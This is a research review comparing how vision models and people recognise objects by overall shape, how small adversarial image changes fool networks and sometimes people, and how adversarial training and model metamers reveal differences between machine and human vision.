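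A high shape bias does not show that a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts, since it can give shape answers from local shape alone. The score can also rise without any change to the network. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) repeated the cue-conflict test with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose across 86 models, by about as much as training on stylised images raises it. They also traced which pixels had influenced the answers of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, and found mostly small, richly textured fragments rather than whole objects.

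### Silhouettes with their parts rearranged

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, first tested CNNs on several kinds of picture with little or no helpful texture. When silhouettes were filled with the texture of another object, the networks made some use of shape for manufactured objects but little or none for animals. They could not name glass figurines or outline drawings, yet they got some silhouettes right. This is odd if the networks use overall shape, since an outline has the same overall shape as a silhouette.

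The researchers suspected that the networks were responding to local pieces of contour. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, explains that they tested this on silhouettes the networks had classified correctly. In one experiment they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. In another they kept the overall shape and made the smooth edges jagged.

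| Change to the silhouette | People | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 28% correct | Same labels as for the intact silhouettes |
| Edges made jagged | No difficulty | No longer accurate |

The result for rearranged parts is more informative than the result for jagged edges. Unfamiliar jagged edges might confuse even a network that uses overall shape, but a network that depended on configuration should not give a scrambled animal the same label as an intact one. However, the experiment used silhouettes that CNNs already classified correctly, and these may be the ones with a telltale part. It therefore shows that the networks can classify such objects without using configuration, but not that they never use it.

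In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tried a subtler change on silhouettes of animals. They cut each one across the middle, mirrored the lower half and rejoined the halves. This kept nearly all the original contours but gave the animal an impossible body. The change made people less accurate, but not CNNs. Making the networks' design or training more brain-like did not make them respond as people did. In York University's announcement of the paper, *Study* (2022), Elder warned that the networks' way of seeing objects could be dangerous in real applications.

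Doshi and colleagues point out that mirroring half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. Some of the networks' stability may therefore come from pictures that barely changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because people did get worse on the same pictures.

### Object anagrams

Doshi and colleagues built a test in which the parts alone cannot give the answer. An *object anagram* is a set of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and another animal in a second arrangement, much as the same letters spell "listen" and "silent". They made the pictures with an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step:

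1. The program divides a field of noise into a grid of four by four squares and picks a random rearrangement of them.
2. The generator works out how to make the noise look slightly more like, say, a wolf.
3. It also works out how to make the rearranged noise look slightly more like an elephant.
4. The program moves the second set of changes back to the original positions, adds it to the first and applies both.
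5. Repeating steps 2 to 4 gives a picture of a wolf whose pieces also make an elephant.

The finished test has 72 pairs of images showing nine kinds of animal. The score is

configural shape score = pairs with both images named correctly / all pairs

Random guessing gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A model that recognised the pieces and ignored their arrangement would give both images the same label. It could name half of the individual images correctly and still score 0.

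| Model | Training | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 (CNN limited to small patches) | Labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | Labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | Labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (vision transformer) | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (vision-language model) | Images matched with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (vision-language model) | Images matched with text | 77.8% |

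People saw each image for 750 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose among nine icons. The best models came close to the human score. With only 72 pairs, a score of 77.8% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between the top scores could be due to chance. The gap between the two ViT-B/16 models is far too large for that. They have the same basic design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (76% and 75%), but the one trained on labels solved 17 pairs and SigLIP solved 56.

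The cause of that gap is harder to identify. SigLIP differs from the label-trained model in its training images as well as its use of text. It also answered by matching each picture to the category names, whereas the label-trained model used its ImageNet categories. But DINOv2 shows that a model can do fairly well without learning from text.

Doshi and colleagues tested networks using three methods known to raise shape bias: training on stylised images, training to withstand adversarial examples, and passing only the strongest activations to the next layer. All had a higher shape bias than their ordinary counterparts but about the same configural score. Across all 86 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64.

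The configural score also predicted a model's robustness to noise better than shape bias did (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.62), and better predicted how far the model relies on the object instead of the background (0.76 against 0.32). This does not prove that configural processing causes either benefit, since large models with a lot of training data may be better at all three.

### How models solve the anagrams

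A network might solve anagrams by using cues at the seams between pieces rather than the whole animal. BagNets help test this because they use small patches, which can straddle a seam but can't cover the whole picture. They solved between one and four of the 72 pairs, although they classify 41% to 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Very local seam cues are therefore not enough for a BagNet. The test does not rule out cues spread over two neighbouring pieces, such as an eye beside an ear, because these would be too large for a BagNet to use.

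DINOv2 is a transformer that divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. Doshi and colleagues tested whether its configural score depends on information from nearby or distant patches. They did this by restricting the exchange of information between patches in selected layers. The score dropped sharply when each patch could receive information only from patches one or two steps away, especially in the middle layers, but barely changed when each patch could receive information only from those further away.

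Two steps in every direction cover about 70 pixels, slightly more than the width of an anagram piece. DINOv2 therefore needs to combine information from more than one piece. The label-trained ViT-B/16, which did badly on the anagrams, depended less on distant patches.

Doshi and colleagues call these long-range interactions necessary and sufficient. There is good evidence that they are necessary, but "sufficient" is too strong because neighbouring patches could still exchange information in the layers the researchers did not change.

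They also compared the activations that different pictures produce. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar activations than two wolves made from different pieces. In the later layers this reversed, and by the end, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces produced the most similar activations throughout.

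### Outlines made of fragments

People can also recognise an object from a broken outline, which requires joining the fragments into a continuous contour. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks. The pictures showed objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, and some pictures reduced the object to a few black-and-white fragments.

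*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) describes the experiment more fully. The researchers varied the number of fragments along the contour, up to as many as would fit without overlapping. People did well even with few fragments, but most networks scored barely above chance (about 8% with 12 categories). Only networks trained on around five billion images began to approach human accuracy.

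People also did better when the fragments were short lines that followed the contour than when they were dots without a direction. Direction helps to show which fragments belong together, so this suggests that people were joining them up. Networks that also did better with lines tended to be more accurate, and the advantage of lines over dots grew with the size of the training set.

The paper concludes that networks may learn contour integration from enough data. But familiarity could explain part of the improvement, because web images include many sketches, logos and dotted drawings.

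### Shading and three-dimensional shape

Silhouettes and outlines leave out the shading that shows how a surface curves. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, made images of digital models of 100 objects in ten categories, showing each object from 12 angles. They then covered the objects with textures, such as butterfly wing on an elephant, and made two versions. One kept the shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another, and the other was a flat silhouette filled with the texture.

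The researchers asked 125 students to name the shape, with no time limit. They also tested three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and SWIN.

| Observer | Shape named correctly, flat | Shape named correctly, with shading |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 92% |
| Average of five networks | 35% | 46% |

The comparison favours people somewhat, because the students knew they should report the shape and the networks had no such instruction. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the networks would score only a little over 60% on the flat images even if every texture answer counted as correct.

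Shading also helped people and networks in different situations. When people saw an object from the front or side, they were right 95% of the time with or without shading. When it faced away, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained more from shading on the front and side views (12 points) than when the object faced away (8 points). Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. This is plausible, but people had little room to improve on the front and side views, and that alone could explain much of the difference.

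Networks trained in other ways do better on three-dimensional shape. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. These networks learned from sequences of views and information about the observer's movement, which is closer to how a person learns by walking around things.

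Models and people could still use different methods to recognise objects, even with equal accuracy. Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026), in *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, studied objects shown only as dots scattered over their surfaces. Models already recognised such objects about as well as people, so the researchers separately altered the density of the dots, the local geometry and the arrangement of the parts. They link humanlike processing to hierarchical abstraction, in which a model builds larger structures out of smaller ones.

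### Why two silhouette studies seem to disagree

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, such as fur, and others filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the inner details but removed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all these conditions, and networks were consistently worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object.

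A month earlier, Athreya and Malladi had reported that 34 of 45 models beat the average person on silhouettes. Both findings can be correct, because a silhouette score depends heavily on the *readout*, the final step that turns a network's activations into a label. In two of the experiments above, replacing the readout alone changed the winner.

| Images | Model | Original readout | New readout | People |
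|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes, 16 categories | CNNs | 54% | 74% | 72–75% |
| Retextured objects with shading, 10 categories | ViT | 62% | 98% | 92% |

The first row compares the CNNs of the 2020 experiment with the ResNet-50 that Athreya and Malladi fitted with a new readout. For the second row, Cutler and colleagues retrained only the last layer of one network. The 98% overstates the network's ability, because the training and test images showed the same 100 objects. Still, the earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have carried much of the necessary shape information. If the New York networks answered with their original labels, as is usual in surveys of this size, part of their deficit probably comes from the readout.

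*ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) is designed to avoid this problem. The benchmark has 68,200 greyscale images of 200 three-dimensional objects seen from different viewpoints. It scores a network by nearest-neighbour matching, which finds the image whose representation is closest to that of a test image and checks whether both show the same object. This needs no labels or fitted readout.

The models differed too. About half of those in Athreya and Malladi's study were commercial multimodal systems, trained on far more images than the usual ImageNet classifier. A collection of more than 200 networks probably consists mainly of classifiers that anyone can download.

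Short viewing times also lowered the human score that Athreya and Malladi's models had to beat. Their ten participants saw each silhouette for only 200 milliseconds and averaged 72%. The students in Cutler and colleagues' experiment had unlimited time and named 87% of the flat shapes. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the students chose among ten categories instead of 16, but Athreya and Malladi's participants would probably have outscored some of the winning models if they had had longer to look.

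Neither silhouette result shows whether a model uses configuration. A silhouette still has ears, legs and a tail, and Baker and colleagues' CNNs gave the same labels when those parts were in the wrong places. A model can therefore beat people on silhouettes by using local contours. A model that does worse than people may still represent the configuration but have a readout that doesn't use it.

### Which models use overall shape

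Vision transformers trained on unlabelled images or on images paired with text come closest to people. The best of them approach the human score on anagrams, the most direct test here of sensitivity to the arrangement of parts. Networks trained on multiple views have matched people in judging three-dimensional shape, which is a different ability. Commercial multimodal models match or beat human scores on briefly shown silhouettes, but this doesn't show whether they rely on the arrangement of parts.

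CNNs trained on ImageNet labels, even those whose training gave them a high shape bias, remain far worse than people at recognising objects by their overall shape. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) blames their design and argues that more data or altered training images will not solve the problem. CNNs do start from small patches, and restricting a transformer to exchanging information over short distances within the image ruined its performance on anagrams.

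But a design that lets distant parts of an image exchange information is not enough. The label-trained ViT-B/16 could pass information between any two patches and still solved only 17 of the 72 anagrams. Cutler and colleagues tested two transformers among their networks. ViT, which can relate distant patches from the start, had the weakest texture bias of all the networks, and SWIN, which begins with small neighbourhoods, had the strongest. But ViT was also trained on about 300 times as many images, so the difference could be due to design or training data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train a CNN and a transformer on the same large collection with the same objective, then test both on the anagrams.

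## Small image changes that fool models but not people

An *adversarial example* is an image changed slightly by optimisation so that a model misclassifies it. Unlike silhouettes, anagrams and cue-conflict images, it often looks unaltered to people. In the best-known demonstration, a CNN labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small for an ordinary image file to store. Such images test whether a model is insensitive to the same changes as people.

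### A search with a size limit

Training a classifier means adjusting the network's numbers to lower its *loss*, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the image:

find the change δ that makes loss(model(x + δ), y) as large as possible, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the image, y is its correct label and ε is the size limit on the change. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 allows each pixel to change by about 3% of the range. In this version, any wrong answer counts as a success. A *targeted* attack instead maximizes the probability of one chosen wrong label, such as "clock" for a photograph of an elephant.

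To find the change, a program calculates the *gradient*, which gives, for each pixel, how much the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program then shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, reduces any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats the process.

This definition requires the model to make a mistake, but the change to the image can be visible. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) judge the mistake by the label that people gave the original image. They stress that people don't have to disagree with the model about the changed image. If adversarial examples had to leave human judgement unchanged, nobody could ask whether they also fool people.

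### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier is simple enough to work through by hand. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive and "truck" if it is negative.

Suppose an image has four pixels whose brightness, relative to the average photograph, is 12, −7, −3 and 6. With weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, the score is 12 + 7 − 3 − 6 = 10, so the answer is "cat". An attacker who may change each pixel by 2 levels darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others, which gives 10, −5, −5 and 8. The score drops to 10 + 5 − 5 − 8 = 2, and the answer is still "cat".

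Suppose a classifier sorts 400-pixel photographs of cats and trucks. In cat photographs, each pixel is on average 1 level brighter or 1 level darker than the overall average, and in truck photographs the pattern is reversed. Each pixel also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 10 levels, so a single pixel is little help in telling the two apart. The classifier adds up all 400 differences from the overall average, flipping the sign for pixels that tend to be darker in cats. Cats then score 400 on average. The random variation mostly cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of 200 (10 × √400), and the classifier is right about 98% of the time. Shifting every pixel 2 levels toward the truck pattern lowers a cat's score by 2 per pixel, so the total drop grows with the number of pixels.

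Now the attacker changes every pixel by 2 levels. This lowers each cat's score by 800 and cuts accuracy on cats to about 2%. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only 40.

A deep network's output often changes roughly linearly with very small changes to an image, even though the network as a whole is nonlinear. An attacker also has 150,528 numbers to adjust in an ordinary input of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels.

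This shows how small changes can have a large effect, but not why networks learn weights that allow it. Many earlier explanations were based on the number of pixels, or on chance patterns that a network picks up from a limited training set. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes mistakes on ordinary noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

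In the 400-pixel example, however, nothing is wrong with the classifier, because the faint pattern distinguishes cats from trucks and would also do so in new photographs.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that much of the vulnerability of real networks has this cause. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With y equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other,

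usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) that an allowed change can produce

A feature is useful if the first quantity is positive, and robust if the second is positive too. If we ignore a rescaling step in the formal definition, each pixel in the example has a usefulness of 1. With changes of up to 2 levels, its robust usefulness is 1 − 2 = −1, so it is a useful but *nonrobust* feature. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't penalize a network for using such features.

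To find out whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. They gave each training photograph a target label, usually a wrong one, and altered it slightly until the network gave that label.
3. They stored the altered photograph under the target label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now count as a cat.
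4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. The table shows the new networks' percentage accuracy on normal test images from CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
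| Altered, target labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, same wrong label for a whole class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most informative. If every dog in the training set is labeled as a cat, a network that learned from the visible content would call dogs in the test set cats and get almost everything wrong. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the network learned a good deal from the adversarial changes, and that the patterns those changes added to make a dog register as "cat" also occur in real photographs of cats.

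Ilyas and colleagues regard the features as real, rather than just quirks of one network or training set, because the features predict the labels of new photographs. They seem nonhuman because people looking at the same pictures see only the wrong labels.

A second experiment did the reverse. The researchers used a robust model, meaning one trained to keep its answer under small adversarial changes. For each training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations in the model's second-to-last layer as the photograph. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images was fairly accurate even under attack. When the researchers built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate on normal images but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training images as well as the training method.

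Nonrobust features could also explain *transfer*, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another with a different design. Two networks trained on similar photographs can easily learn the same faint patterns, but they are unlikely to share accidental flaws. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

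### Objections to the feature account

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several responses to the paper, with replies from its authors.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered pictures contained faint traces of features that people can see. For example, pushing a dog towards "cat" might make it look slightly like a cat. Goh trained a simple classifier using only features that were provably robust. Its accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after training on the random-label set, but only 6.8% after training on the set with one wrong label per class. Visible features therefore explain part of the first result but apparently none of the second. Goh compares the 23.5% with an overall accuracy of 88%, which seems to be the figure for simplified ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so visible features account for a larger share of the accuracy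 than Goh's comparison suggests.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, while examples from an ordinary attack fooled the freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new examples, a network trained on them classified only 2.5% of normal test images correctly. This suggests that some adversarial examples exploit flaws in a single network and contain nothing that helps another network classify normal images.

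Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, fixing networks' flaws will not get rid of the problem. This reasonably defends their argument, but not the words "not bugs" in the title.

Nakkiran's figures for the ordinary attack also suggest that the original result depends on details such as the limit on the size of the change. With one limit, the new network was right on 23.7% of test images but gave the answer it would have learned from the visible content on 40.4%, so the visible content had more influence than the hidden pattern. With a different limit, it was right on 33.2% and gave the answer based on visible content on 27.3%.

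*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises another challenge. It argues that if nonrobust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. A feature that only helps predict labels would be useful in a much narrower sense.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asks in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) whether such features belong to the objects or are *artefacts*, products of the way images are recorded or processed. A lens flare, for example, is a good sign of a bright light nearby, but the camera produces it. The relabelling experiment cannot settle this question, because its training and test photographs come from the same collection and would share any artefacts. A pattern that predicts well within that collection might not do so in photographs taken with a different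 camera.

### Whether people are immune

Firestone's example of altered images that fool people as well as networks comes from Elsayed and colleagues. They used three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each change had to fool all ten CNNs in a set, each fitted with the model of the retina. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and chose between the two classes. The changes were visible (ε = 32), but a person with time to look would still see the picture as its original class.

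Any visible disturbance might cause errors, so the researchers also tested pictures with the same changes flipped upside down. Most participants did worse with the adversarial version than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and report that errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points.

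In another condition, both available answers were wrong. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three pairs of classes. This is better evidence than the extra errors that people and models share a sensitivity to these changes, because a change that only degraded the image would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

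Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, worked mostly with *fooling images*, meaningless pictures that networks confidently label as familiar objects. They asked 200 people to guess which label a CNN had given to each of 48 such images. When choosing between the network's label and one random alternative, people picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When all 48 labels were shown, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

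Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argue in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the 88% figure exaggerates the agreement. A participant who matched the network on two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it, and by the same method 45% of blindfolded people would also have counted as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. A few of the images looked like the object the network named, such as a chain-link fence.

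The researchers then showed new participants ten of the images with four labels each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared an obvious feature with the image, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, a picture of a glowing orange curve came with the labels "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had been over 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 categories available. The researchers chose the competing labels by their own judgement, so these may have been especially hard alternatives. Still, people seem to associate colours and curves with labels much as the network does, but without the same confidence about which label is right.

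Fooling images are also poor evidence about the effects of small changes to photographs. Veerabadran and colleagues studied those changes without brief exposures. In their most careful experiment, 389 people compared two nearly identical versions of a photograph for as long as they liked. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be changed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others. Someone who just preferred the sharper picture would choose the same version both times, so image quality cannot explain choices that shift consistently with the question.

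The changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels, and across all sizes people chose the targeted version 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of only 2 levels, people chose it on 52% of trials, and a neural network that was not used to make the changes chose it on 85.3%. Chance was 50%, so the effect on the network was about 18 times as large as the effect on people.

Lapses of attention pull the human figure towards 50%, but they probably don't explain so large a gap. When people had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels. The patterns therefore have some influence on human vision, but people notice it only when the main content of the picture cannot guide their answer. In networks, the same patterns can override the main content. "Nonhuman" is too strong for at least some of these features, since people are sensitive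 to them but give them very little weight.

People tended to find changes made with a vision transformer more like the target than changes made with a CNN of similar accuracy. The transformer's changes followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

### Adversarial training

The most established defence is to attack the network throughout its training. *Adversarial training* solves two problems, one inside the other:

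choose the network's numbers to minimise the average, over training images, of [the maximum of loss(model(x + δ), y) over all allowed changes δ]

For each batch of images, adversarial training first searches for the most harmful changes, then adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly. The search usually takes ten steps, so training needs about nine times as much compute as it would without the search, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

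For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The attacker can always lower the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A pixel is therefore worth using only if its average difference for a class is larger than ε.

Suppose the 400 pixels from the earlier example are background, and the image has another 100 pixels where a cat's ears would be. The ear pixels differ from the average by 10 levels for each class, with a standard deviation of 50. The most accurate ordinary classifier uses both groups. Adversarial training with ε = 2 produces a classifier that uses only the ear pixels, because the background pixels differ by only 1 level.

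| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy after changes of up to 2 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 39% |
| Adversarial | 97.7% | 94.5% |

The robust classifier loses some accuracy because the background pattern was real information. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this loss is not always necessary, because on some data a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

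The example also helps explain why robust models' gradients often look meaningful to people. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights, which we can display as a picture. In the ordinary classifier, each background pixel has 2.5 times the weight of an ear pixel because the background varies less, so the picture is mostly speckle. The robust classifier's picture shows only the ears.

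Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes whose data follow bell-shaped distributions, limiting the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. In the worst case, a robust classifier's gradient aligns more closely with the direction from one class's centre to the other's than a standard classifier's does. Changing an image along that gradient is therefore more like a real change of class. A readable gradient shows that a model responds to changes people can see, but testing whether robust models share human categories requires a separate experiment with synthesised images.

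### Robust accuracy in 2026

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks models using a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a more effective attack. The table gives the most robust models listed in spring 2026. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

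| Test set | Size limit (ε) | Accuracy on normal images | Robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 75.2% | 42.7% | 32.6 points |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 78.6% | 59.7% | 18.9 points |

Ordinary networks have a robust accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under the same limits, so adversarial training has achieved a lot. But progress has been slow on CIFAR-10, a test set of tiny pictures in ten classes. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, a model from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.0% and one from 2020 has 65.9%. Bartoldson and colleagues published the leading model in 2024.

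Robustness to small changes does not guarantee robustness to ordinary disturbances. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures in heavy simulated fog, while three networks robust to small changes got only 22% to 39% right. Adversarial training does help, however, when results are averaged over many kinds of disturbance.

### When people misread the altered images too

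Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data to predict how accurate adversarial training could make models on altered images. Their formula predicts a limit of about 90% on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited computing power. Reaching human accuracy, which they also estimate at about 90%, would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

To find out why the limit was below 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which attacks had fooled their best network. Three members of the team classified the altered images and were right on about 64% of them on average. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that too few of the three people and GPT-4 could still recognise the original object. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One altered horse, for instance,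 no longer looked like a horse to people. Counting such an answer as a mistake lowers the network's score even though the answer matches what most of the people saw.

Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%, so a gap of 17 points remains. Both human figures assume that people would correctly classify every attacked image that the network classified correctly, which is generous for such tiny pictures. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against changes designed to fool them. The sample of three researchers is also very small.

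GPT-4 classified 44% of the 2,629 altered images correctly, well below the human average. This only roughly indicates how sensitive vision-language models are to such changes. GPT-4 was not tested on the unaltered versions, so some of its errors may come from the images' low resolution. It is also far behind the multimodal models of 2026.

People probably misread so many of these images because the network under attack was robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that adversarial examples from robust models fool people more easily. A faint speckle can fool an ordinary network, but once a network has been trained not to rely on such patterns, the attacker has to alter features that people use too.

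## Images synthesised to expose disagreement with people

Adversarial examples exploit a model's oversensitivity to changes that people can barely see. A model can also have the opposite fault, failing to register a difference that people notice at once. If a network produced the same activations for a photograph of a dog and a square of random static, it would classify both as "dog" with equal confidence, and testing it only on photographs would never reveal the problem.

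*Metamers* are stimuli that differ physically but look identical, so they show which information a visual system discards. A mixture of red and green light, for example, can look the same as pure yellow light, because the eye has only three kinds of colour receptor and both lights excite them equally. *MAME* (2025), a paper on exploring metamers with human feedback, notes that such matches led to the discovery that people do not sense light wavelength by wavelength.

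A *model metamer* is a synthesised image that produces nearly the same internal activations in a model as a given natural image. Suppose a classifier adds the first and third pixels of a four-pixel image and subtracts the second and fourth. It gives the images (12, −7, −3, 6) and (60, 50, 0, 0) the same score, 10. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that if a layer responds to r independent directions of change in an input of d numbers, small changes in the other d − r directions leave it nearly unchanged. An ordinary input image has 150,528 numbers and the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048, so at least 148,480 directions leave that layer nearly unchanged, compared with three in the four-pixel example.

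People must also discard information to recognise a dog from any angle, so it is not surprising that model metamers exist. People may or may not be able to recognise them.

### Matching a photograph's activations from noise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers in four steps:

1. They chose a layer of a network and recorded its activations, A, for a photograph.
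2. They created an image of faint random noise and recorded the same layer's activations, A′.
3. A program repeatedly adjusted the noise image's pixels to reduce the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where the double bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers. It took 24,000 steps and left the network itself unchanged.
4. They kept the image only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of images, and the network put both in the same category.

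The search works much like an adversarial attack, but it is designed to keep the activations fixed and has no limit on how much it can change the image. In a network that passes information only forwards, images whose activations match at one layer also match at every later layer, though earlier layers can still respond differently. Feather and colleagues did not steer the search towards natural-looking images, because that could have hidden the differences they were looking for.

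The experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories. Online participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a mask, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people categorised about 89% of natural photographs correctly. Each experiment had about 20 participants, and no participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

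Participants did not have to judge whether a metamer looked identical to its photograph. That test would have been too strict, because a person might notice a shifted shadow that doesn't affect what the object is, and a network trained only to name objects need not preserve such details.

Feather and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet and then five trained on larger collections. Metamers from the early layers closely resembled the original photographs. People recognised fewer and fewer metamers from later layers, and their accuracy was near chance for the last layers, although the networks still classified these images correctly. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise. People's answers to them had no reliable pattern, so the images apparently contained no hints that led different people to the same wrong guess.

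Training without labels made little difference to the late layers. Training on stylised photographs, which raises shape bias, did not make metamers more recognisable either. Feather and colleagues found the same problem in networks that recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

In the main comparison, people recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained vision networks more often than those of standard networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. But even with adversarial training, late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than photographs. Asking people to choose among 16 categories also makes even badly distorted images seem more recognisable than they are.

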